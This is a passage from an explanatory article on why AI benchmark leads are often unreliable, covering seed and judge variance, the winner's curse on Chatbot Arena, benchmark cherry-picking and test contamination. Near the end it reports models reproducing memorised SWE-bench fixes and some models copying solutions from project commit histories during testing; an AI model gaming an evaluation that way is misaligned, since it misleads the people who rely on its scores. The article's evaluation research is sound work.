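Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the losses as overfitting, meaning that the methods had adapted to the older test. Falling scores alone would be weak evidence, because the 2025 questions were harder and Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself dropped from 20.7% to 8.7%. The loss of the lead is stronger evidence, but each test has only 30 questions, and the methods might have kept some of their lead on a different 30. Leaked 2024 questions could also explain the losses.

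The ten seeds in this study controlled only how the models sampled their answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded each trained model and did not repeat the training. Their results therefore show that DeepScaleR's released model is better than its starting point, but not how often the same training method would produce a model as good.

### Later re-tests with repeated training

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and researchers have proposed many variants of it. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method, using a different random seed each time, and testing the results on 1,319 school mathematics problems.

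With 19 comparisons, the usual 5% significance threshold is too loose. If every variant were exactly as good as DPO and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one variant looked significantly different from DPO. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.26%.

No variant beat DPO by that standard. The best, ORPO, led by 4.1 points (53.9% to 49.8%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large 1.3% of the time, which would have counted as significant in a paper that tested only ORPO. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points, but it scored highest in Li's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the ranking may not hold at other sizes.

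Li also found a bug in PyTorch's data-loading code that made training runs with different seeds identical. Anyone who relied on those runs would have measured no variation and treated even a tiny gap as real. Li warns that the bug probably affects other studies.

Newer papers still report leads that are small compared with the noise. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026), the proposed model scored 54.2 ± 6.4% on AIME 2024 over four rounds, and a comparison model scored 50.8 ± 8.0%. The sampling error of that gap is about 5 points, so the 3.3-point lead is weak evidence by itself. However, the proposed model led on all nine benchmarks, which would be unlikely if the two models were equally good, although the benchmarks are all in mathematics and may not be fully independent. The paper notes that the ± values leave out variation between training runs.

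### Leads that depend on a few tasks

A model's average lead can be larger than chance variation and still come from a small part of the benchmark. Oh's three tests check for this. The table shows two invented examples of leads across five tasks, both with the same average.

| | Broad lead | Narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | +4 | +14 |
| Task 2 | +4 | −1 |
| Task 3 | +3 | −1 |
| Task 4 | +1 | −1 |
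| Task 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Average lead | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Effect size (average ÷ standard deviation) | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Win rate (share of tasks won) | 80% | 20% |
| Breakdown point (share of tasks to remove) | 60% | 20% |

To pass, a lead needs an effect size above 0.2, a win rate above 60% and a breakdown point above 20%. The broad lead meets all three thresholds, while the narrow lead meets only the one for effect size.

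Oh applied the tests to pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech, video, tables and time series. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. On MMLU, failures were most common near the top, at 53% among the ten best models and 20% among the best 60. Using more subjects did not reduce failures.

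Requiring a lead to pass all three tests may be too strict, though Oh argues that each threshold is lenient. Earlier researchers had recommended a win rate of 75%, for example. When Oh lowered the requirement to a bare majority of tasks, between 35% and 75% of pairs still failed. Oh suggests only that authors describe a narrow lead as narrow, not that a model must pass the tests to count as progress.

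A comparison that passes these tests still needs a standard error. On a speech-recognition leaderboard with eight datasets, 54% of model pairs passed all three tests, but only 9% differed significantly in a standard significance test. With so few datasets, one model can consistently lead another by chance.

### When a language model gives the marks

Many benchmarks for open-ended writing use another language model as the judge, which adds a new source of variation because judges differ in which systems they favour. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, using questions from three well-known benchmarks and a fourth, specially selected set. The smallest gap that such a test can detect is roughly:

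smallest detectable gap = 1.96 × √(2 × (a / n + b / j + c / (n × j)))

The number of questions is n and the number of judges is j. The systems' relative scores vary between questions by a and between judges by b, and c is the remaining noise. Adding questions shrinks the first and third terms, but b stays at its full size if there is only one judge. Repeating a 30-question test has the same kind of limit.

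With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions, this measurement floor ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand then collected 60 improvements from published papers and converted them to the same scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points, below even the lowest floor. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 conversation prompts, were below its floor of 0.54.

The MT-Bench result is the most direct comparison, because most of the other papers used benchmarks that Anand did not measure. Anand treats 60 to 73% as an upper limit on the share of all the gains that fall below the floor. The floor was slightly lower with MT-Bench's own marking instructions than with Anand's. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and judgments were more reliable without them. The floor applies to claims that a system is better in general, but a smaller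 gap can be enough to show that one particular judge prefers it.

Judgments agreed far more when judges chose the better of two answers than when they gave scores. But the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The median gain in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so failing to balance the order could by itself produce a larger lead than that.

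### Not shown to be better, or shown to be equal

To show that two systems are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to choose the largest gap that would not matter and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Finding that a lead could be due to chance is not enough.

Open-RS1 led R1-Distill by 0.2 points on AIME 2024. Counting only sampling error, the 95% interval runs from about −4.6 to 5.0. At least on these questions, this rules out the gain of 10 to 15 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues say Open-RS1's developers reported, but it does not rule out a gain or loss of 4 points. Li's result for ORPO is also inconclusive, since a 4-point lead that misses a strict threshold is poor evidence that ORPO and DPO are equally good.

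*The Illusion of Diversity* reports that its method led a rival, AEPO, by 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1, and describes the method as competitive rather than superior. The whole interval is below 2 points, so the two methods are equivalent for a user who would switch only for a gain that large. The interval is too wide to show whether one method is better by half a point, which matters to some users.

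## Reporting the best of many runs, versions and benchmarks

Luck is as likely to raise an old system's score as a new one's, unless a team chooses which results to report after seeing them. For example, a team might run its system ten times and publish only the highest score. Luck raises some of the ten scores and lowers others, so the highest tends to overstate how well the system performs. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

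### The arithmetic of the winner's curse

Suppose a team has ten versions of a model that are all equally good. Each would score 70% on an unlimited test, but on the real test luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score is below a given value only if all ten scores are. If each score has a 93.3% chance of being below that value, the chance for all ten is 0.933¹⁰, or one half. In a normal distribution, the value in question lies 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which here is 77.5%. So half the time, the best of the ten versions will score more than 77.5%. Its expected score is slightly higher:

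expected best score = true level + c × standard deviation = 70 + 1.54 × 5 = 77.7%

The team has gained nearly 8 points without improving the model. If it tests the winning version again on new questions, the expected score is 70%. The factor c depends only on the number of versions.

| Versions tried | c | Gain if the standard deviation is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points |
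| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. The gain is smaller on a longer test, because luck affects the scores less. In the invented comparison of models A and B, the luck specific to each model on the 1,000 shared questions has a standard deviation of about 1 point. Reporting the best of ten equally good versions of A would therefore add about 1.5 points to its score, half of A's reported lead.

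In practice, versions usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5 (because 3² + 4² = 5²), and the best of ten is again 7.7 points above the average. On average, 9/25 of that gain, or 2.8 points, is real, and the other 4.9 points disappear in a new test.

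### Choosing among runs, checkpoints and prompts

A training run usually leaves several checkpoints, and the team has to pick one. If it picks the one with the best benchmark score, the published score will be too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. The team can avoid this by using scores on a separate set of questions to pick the checkpoint, then running the benchmark once.

Researchers may also be tempted to run a finished model several times and report only the best score. That score is typically above the average by about half the gap between the best and worst scores. For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times each, reporting only the best run would therefore add 1 to 3 points, more than the typical margin of a new record on SWE-bench Verified.

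Teams also search for good prompts, often with software that writes and tests many of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two teams whose systems were equally good. Each team tried several versions on the same 500 questions and reported its best score. Team B always tried three versions. When team A also tried three, its score was 1.5 points too high and it beat team B 48% of the time. With ten versions, A's score was 3.1 points too high and it won 76% of the time. With 50, its score was 4.0 points too high and it won 94% of the time.

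### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π. The chance that model i beats model j is π_i / (π_i + π_j). On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

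Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. From battles collected between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for vision models. They found no private versions from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

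Singh and colleagues estimated by simulation how much this helped, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. The objection is sound. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck alone produces on the site. Scores that far apart would mostly reflect real differences in how much voters like the versions.

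In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but noise alone is enough to cause the winner's curse. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points per score. Publishing the better score of two identical copies would therefore add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 22.

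Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. This figure may be lower because more votes reduce the effect of luck. Luck seems to add roughly 10 to 25 points. An 11-point lead means winning less than 52% of the votes, but it can still move a model past several rivals when their scores are close.

Arena also argued that the exaggeration fades as new users vote on the released model. This is an advantage over a fixed benchmark, but it takes time, so the score is least reliable on launch day, when the company announces it. If the first 3,000 votes still count, it takes 3,000 new votes to halve an 11-point exaggeration and 27,000 to cut it to about 1 point.

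The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Arena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that every provider could test models privately, and that large companies submitted more models because they developed more. But it promised to state explicitly in future that providers may test multiple versions, so smaller developers may well not have known this. Singh and colleagues kept their finding about private testing when they presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

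Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets a company test several versions anonymously, as far as the site has capacity. Arena shares the results privately with the company, which may withdraw a version during testing. If the company later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Testing of an already public model cannot be stopped, and Arena publishes the result. These rules deal with part of the winner's curse but omit two of Singh and colleagues' main recommendations, to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

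New votes cannot remove every advantage of private testing, because each private version also brings its developer prompts from the site's users. In Singh and colleagues' tests, going from one version to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against a rival from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. Its score on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. If the result does carry over, later votes would confirm the gain, because the model would suit the site's users better, even though it would be no better at other work.

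### The arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but users of the public model were puzzled that it ranked above models they found better. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

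The site's operators confirmed that the version was different. In a statement quoted on software developer Willison's blog (2025), they said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, added the public version to the site and changed their policy.

More votes would only have made the customised model's score more precise, so they would not have corrected this ranking. The remedy was to test the model that the public could use. Arena now requires a company that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

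### Choosing the benchmarks

If a company compares its model with an equally good one on 20 benchmarks, its model will lead on about ten. If the announcement shows only those ten, the model will look consistently better.

Different benchmarks also favour different methods, so choosing which benchmarks to report can make a method look better even when luck plays no part. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 methods for predicting how quantities such as sales or traffic will change. It ranked the methods by forecasting error on a range of common datasets, then searched for the small groups of datasets on which each method looked best.

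| Datasets in the comparison | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. Choosing which four datasets to report could make any one of six of the 13 methods rank first. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet Informer could rank first overall on a chosen set of five datasets, and TCN on a chosen set of six. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still rank in the top three.

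These figures show what selection could do, not how often researchers do it. Roque and colleagues count even a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking, and many authors use the datasets that earlier papers used. But an outsider who repeats the experiment on the same datasets will get the same ranking, and can discover the problem only by testing on others.

Selection can even make a useless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets for classifying time series, proposes a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every series and compares the rest in the usual way. This clearly beat the same comparison on complete series on 20 hand-picked datasets, but was no improvement on the whole archive. A reader who saw only the 20 results could not tell whether the researchers had chosen the datasets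 before or after seeing the scores.

Companies have wide choice over which benchmarks to report when they announce a model. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in 2025 announcements, 89 appeared for only one model. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements they analysed. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they reported for their own models, and OpenAI accounted for ten of these.

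Baack and colleagues saw only the results that companies chose to highlight, so they could not check whether the missing ones were worse. There are harmless reasons for the variety. A model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code, and companies had begun to promote agents, for which older benchmarks were unsuitable. The study also left out model cards, the technical documents in which companies may report further results. Still, a reader who sees a model lead on eight benchmarks does not know how many others the company ran.

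### Choosing which studies to publish

Selection can inflate published gains even if every team runs only one experiment and reports it faithfully. Suppose many teams try methods that each improve a score by 1 point, and each team measures its gain with a standard error of 2 points. If only statistically significant gains are published, a team must measure a gain of at least 3.9 points to publish. About 7% of the teams will do so, and their average measured gain will be 4.8 points, nearly five times the true gain.

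When a paper reports the best of many results, a re-test should find a smaller gain on average, even if nobody made a mistake. Including the failed attempts would correct the overestimate, but they are hard to find. In research on fluid equations, for example, McGreivy and Hakim found hardly any abstracts that reported a negative result.

### Why selection needs no dishonesty

A company with ten versions of a model should release the best one. LMArena, as the operators of Chatbot Arena then called themselves, described private testing as a way for companies to learn what to release, and it can work well for that. But the company exaggerates the model's performance when it reports the same score it used to choose that version.

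Researchers can also select their best results without noticing. A team is more likely to look for mistakes and try again after a poor result than after a good one. If three colleagues each try a few settings and pass on only their best one, nobody may know how many the team tried in total.

Competition makes the habit hard to give up. A company that reports a typical score while every rival reports the best of ten is at a disadvantage of nearly 8 points in the first example above. Willison makes this criticism of Chatbot Arena. The operators had answered that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, but the company can release whichever version scored highest, which gives it a reason to submit dozens. First place is valuable enough that the leader can change within days. In November 2024 a Google model took the lead on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another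 Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think Google is unlikely to have retaken the lead so quickly without testing several versions at once.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks now serve as marketing tools as much as scientific ones. A company announcing a model has little to gain commercially from publishing results on tests where a competitor scored higher.

### A statistical correction

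The simplest correction is to choose the winner on one half of the questions and report its score on the other half. This removes the winner's curse, but the result depends on how the questions were split, and the score uses only half of them.

Zhang and colleagues propose a refinement called SIREN, which works on the prompts or other configurations that remain after a search:

1. Freeze the shortlist, and take a set of questions that the search did not use.
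2. Divide the questions at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat with new divisions, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN calculates a confidence interval by randomly changing how much each question counts and recalculating an approximation of the result, 2,000 times in the main experiments. This accounts for how different questions might have led to different weights.

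In the simulation with equally good systems, SIREN's error stayed within 0.3 points, while the best score was too high by up to 4.0 points. Zhang and colleagues then tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 11 language models and two programs that search for prompts. Compared with a common reference value, the best prompt's score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search program. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

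This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value is the expected score under SIREN's own weighting. In the main experiments, the weights were nearly equal. For example, two prompts that scored 30% and 40% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. Most of the apparent exaggeration may therefore be the real difference between the best prompt's score and a weighted average across all the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared each method with the score its own choice would get on new questions, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for reporting the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. The winner's curse was evidently small in this experiment, though the simulation shows it can be much larger.

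SIREN also requires every shortlisted candidate's answers, which outsiders rarely have. Outsiders who know how many versions a company tried and the standard error of the scores can multiply the standard error by c to estimate the largest exaggeration to expect from luck. If they know only the winner's score, they have to test the winner on new questions.

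## Test material the model has already seen

New questions also guard against the possibility that the model may have seen the old ones during training. Language models train on huge collections of web pages and code, and many benchmarks are on the web, some with their answers. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for such collections, classifies 27.7% of MMLU questions and 32.6% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, as contaminated in one open training set.

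### Contamination, faulty splits and test reuse

Contamination is easy to confuse with two other faults that distort comparisons in different ways:

- **Contamination:** test items have leaked into a model's training data. Each developer collects its own data, so a leak can help one model and not its rival.
- **Faulty split:** the benchmark comes with a training part and a test part, and some items are in both. Everyone who follows the instructions then trains on test answers. The effect can still be uneven. A method that looks up the most similar training text, like the gzip classifier, profits fully from an exact copy, while a method that learns general patterns may profit less.
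- **Test reuse:** nobody trains on the test items, but researchers keep the design choices that raise the test score and drop the others. Over the years, their methods adapt to the quirks of one test. This favours newer methods and teams that run the test often.

### Equal and unequal leaks

Suppose a model gets a share p of unseen questions right and has memorised the answers to a share c of the test. If the memorised questions are of average difficulty, its score is:

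score = p + c × (1 − p)

Suppose two models would each get 70% on unseen questions. If both have memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, both score 73%, which is too high but still a tie. If only model A has memorised them, it wins by 73% to 70%, and its whole lead comes from memorisation. When both models have memorised the same tenth, a real gap also shrinks slightly, because the weaker model would have got more of those questions wrong. True scores of 74% and 71% become 76.6% and 73.9%, so the gap falls from 3 points to 2.7.

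A deliberate leak can have a much larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 42.5%. On two of the six, the contaminated version also beat a third version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

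Comparing a model's scores on old and fresh questions gives an estimate of how much it gains from having seen the old ones, provided the two sets are equally hard. In *CoEval* (2026), a small model that had memorised 200 public science questions scored 100% on them and 74% on fresh ones. But a model that had not seen the public questions also scored about 10 points higher on them than on the fresh ones, so memorisation accounts for only about 16 of the 26 points.

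### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

After training with random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but did little for Llama, Wu and colleagues checked whether the Qwen model had seen the test problems during training. Its training data is not public, so they gave the model the first 60% of each problem's text, let it continue with greedy decoding, and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

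| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two sets are newer than the model. The drop from 20% to zero between the two AIME years makes leaked questions a plausible reason why some leads on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025.

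The more of a problem the model sees, the easier it is to guess the rest. With 80% of each MATH-500 problem, even Llama completes 17.8% of them, because the last few words are often predictable. With 60%, guessing rarely works. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with Llama's 2.4%. That is nearly three-quarters of the 72.2% it scored on the full problems.

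Because this leak is large and very unequal between the two models, MATH-500 is a poor measure of any lead Qwen2.5 has over Llama. Qwen2.5 may well still be ahead, since Wu and colleagues found signs that it was also stronger on arithmetic problems it could not have seen.

Wu and colleagues had built those problems to test whether the leak explained the gains from random rewards. Qwen2.5 might instead be so good at mathematics that almost any training improves it, in which case random rewards should also work on clean problems. Their RandomCalculation set contains computer-generated expressions combining whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. They trained on 700 of the five-step problems and checked progress on the other 300, then did the same with ten-step problems.

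The correct answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for a model's answer a when the correct answer is b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

They also add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model gives 50.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.004 = 0.796.

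With rewards for correctness, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought small gains at most, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward for correctness, performance collapsed. They concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by getting the model to recall memorised answers.

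Their explanation depends on how GRPO, the training algorithm, limits the change one update can make to a token's probability, here to 20% of its previous value in either direction. By their analysis, random rewards tend to pull a probability back up when it falls below this range and back down when it rises above it. But a token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so only the upward pull is left. Training on random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to produce, such as a memorised answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites a rival study that argues this effect is too small to matter.

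### Random rewards on clean problems

Later studies disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account. It reports the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo. On the clean LiveMathBench, the model improved on only a few questions, and they were the same ones whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the model had learned to lay out its answers better.

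Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains from random rewards even though no test material had leaked. They trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, on newly generated school arithmetic. The checkpoints came from mid-training, a late training phase that uses more carefully chosen data. For one early mid-training checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, however, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

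In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions used in training with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score on real questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Training without any information about correct answers can evidently bring out an ability the model already has.

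Random rewards can therefore work without a leak, and Wu and colleagues went too far in ruling out every other cause. RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in content as well as contamination, since long arithmetic problems with decimal answers are unlike competition problems. The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is much stronger than the evidence that this caused the whole gain.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

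In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had built in 2024 by having engineers filter an older set of problems. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that some tasks were broken and that models had memorised some of the fixes.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 are sound. The flaws fell into three groups:

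- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. One test for pylint, a code checker, imports a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for extra functions. One problem describes a single bug in sympy, a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
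- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

To look for memorised fixes, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of the 500 problems for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not given too much away. OpenAI's post shows a few striking examples but does not say how many problems each model remembered, so readers cannot tell which model gained most.

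A broken test can require something the task description doesn't ask for, so a model that remembers the project can pass it when an equally good programmer without that memory would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it.

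Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of unstated names on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Parts of tasks that depended on an unstated name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that did not. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, but removing the tests left the overall ranking mostly unchanged.

The ranking on SWE-bench Verified also seems to hold when suspect problems are removed. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether a model could complete rare snippets from a project's code, which would suggest that it had trained on the project. It then checked whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. Removing the suspect problems left 174 of the 500 for eight of the top ten agents in October 2025, and 149 for the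 two based on GPT-5.

On the remaining problems, the top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7% and the tenth-ranked agent's from 70.4% to 62.1%. No agent overtook another, although two pairs became tied. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests had changed the ranking more.

Some of the fall in scores comes from harder problems rather than contamination. Problems that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 14% of the remaining set but only 8% of the full benchmark. If the leading agent had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3% on the remaining set. The harder mix therefore accounts for more than half of its 4.1-point drop.

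### Rankings on rebuilt tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of test reuse in image recognition. Researchers had tuned their models on the same two test sets for almost a decade. The team built new ones, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures. They took the images from the original sources and repeated the selection process as closely as they could.

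Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The drop could have come from chance, adaptation to the old test, or harder new images. Chance could not explain it, because 10,000 images give a 95% interval of about one point either way. Adaptation would have made progress on the old test bring smaller and smaller gains on the new one, but each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Harder images were the most likely cause. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores.

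The order of the models hardly changed, though there were small swaps among the very best. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images and the fourth-placed model came first, both with 72.2%. The stable order is reassuring about test reuse, but it provides little evidence about contamination, because image models of that period mostly trained on a known set of pictures and not on the whole web.

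Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They tested the models on GSM8k, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by humans with similar numbers of steps and sizes of answers. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder. Some models still did up to 8% worse on it. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new set at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

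Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests partial memorisation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, so Zhang and colleagues doubted that cleaner data explained the leading developers' results. They thought it more likely that a strong model can solve school problems whether or not it has seen them. The same amount of leaked test material can therefore raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's, and a contaminated Phi model could outscore a clean rival of equal ability.

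Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether leaks change rankings. They took existing results for 47 public models on four benchmarks and ranked the models twice, once on the original questions and once on paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed clear signs that a leak had favored the model. The method could detect a large leak, since two models deliberately trained on GSM8k's test questions fell 10 and 17 places on the paraphrases.

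But a correlation over 47 models of very different quality stays high even when models ranked next to each other swap places, and a claim to beat the state of the art is usually about the order of the top two. The largest shift among the public models was three places, which could change the leader. These were also older models, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Xiao and Cheng note that the method can miss leaks in reasoning models and in models trained on paraphrases.

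### Remedies and their limits

**Date cutoffs.** Testers can limit a test to questions published after the model's training cutoff. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding recent questions for this reason, and protein-structure researchers similarly test on newly published structures. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that a recent date alone doesn't establish that the model hasn't seen the material. A new question may be an old one with different numbers. Developers also don't always publish a cutoff. Where one was missing, Wu, He and colleagues had to assume it was three months before the model's release.

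A question that has never been public is unlikely to be in a model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first. Testing commercial models still meant sending the questions to the companies' servers, so they held back some spare problems in case the set leaked. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. Engineers could audit SWE-bench Verified only because they could read its tests.

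Newly written test items are expensive to make and hard to match to the original test in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 draft problems to get their final 1,205. If the new questions are harder, as in Recht and colleagues' experiment, even a model that never saw the original test will score lower on them. A program can generate unseen problems cheaply, but only of a narrow kind.

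A benchmark that replaces a contaminated one can also share its other faults. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and its own check had found fewer memorised fixes there. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. The news site The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This kind of leak happens during the test, so clean training data would not prevent it.

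**Similarity filters.** Developers can search their training data for test items and delete the matches. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical method:

1. Convert the benchmark's text to lower case and remove very common words.
2. Cut the rest into overlapping sequences of 13 words.
3. Discard standard phrases, and any sequence that is also in the benchmark's own training part.
4. Search the training data for the remaining sequences.

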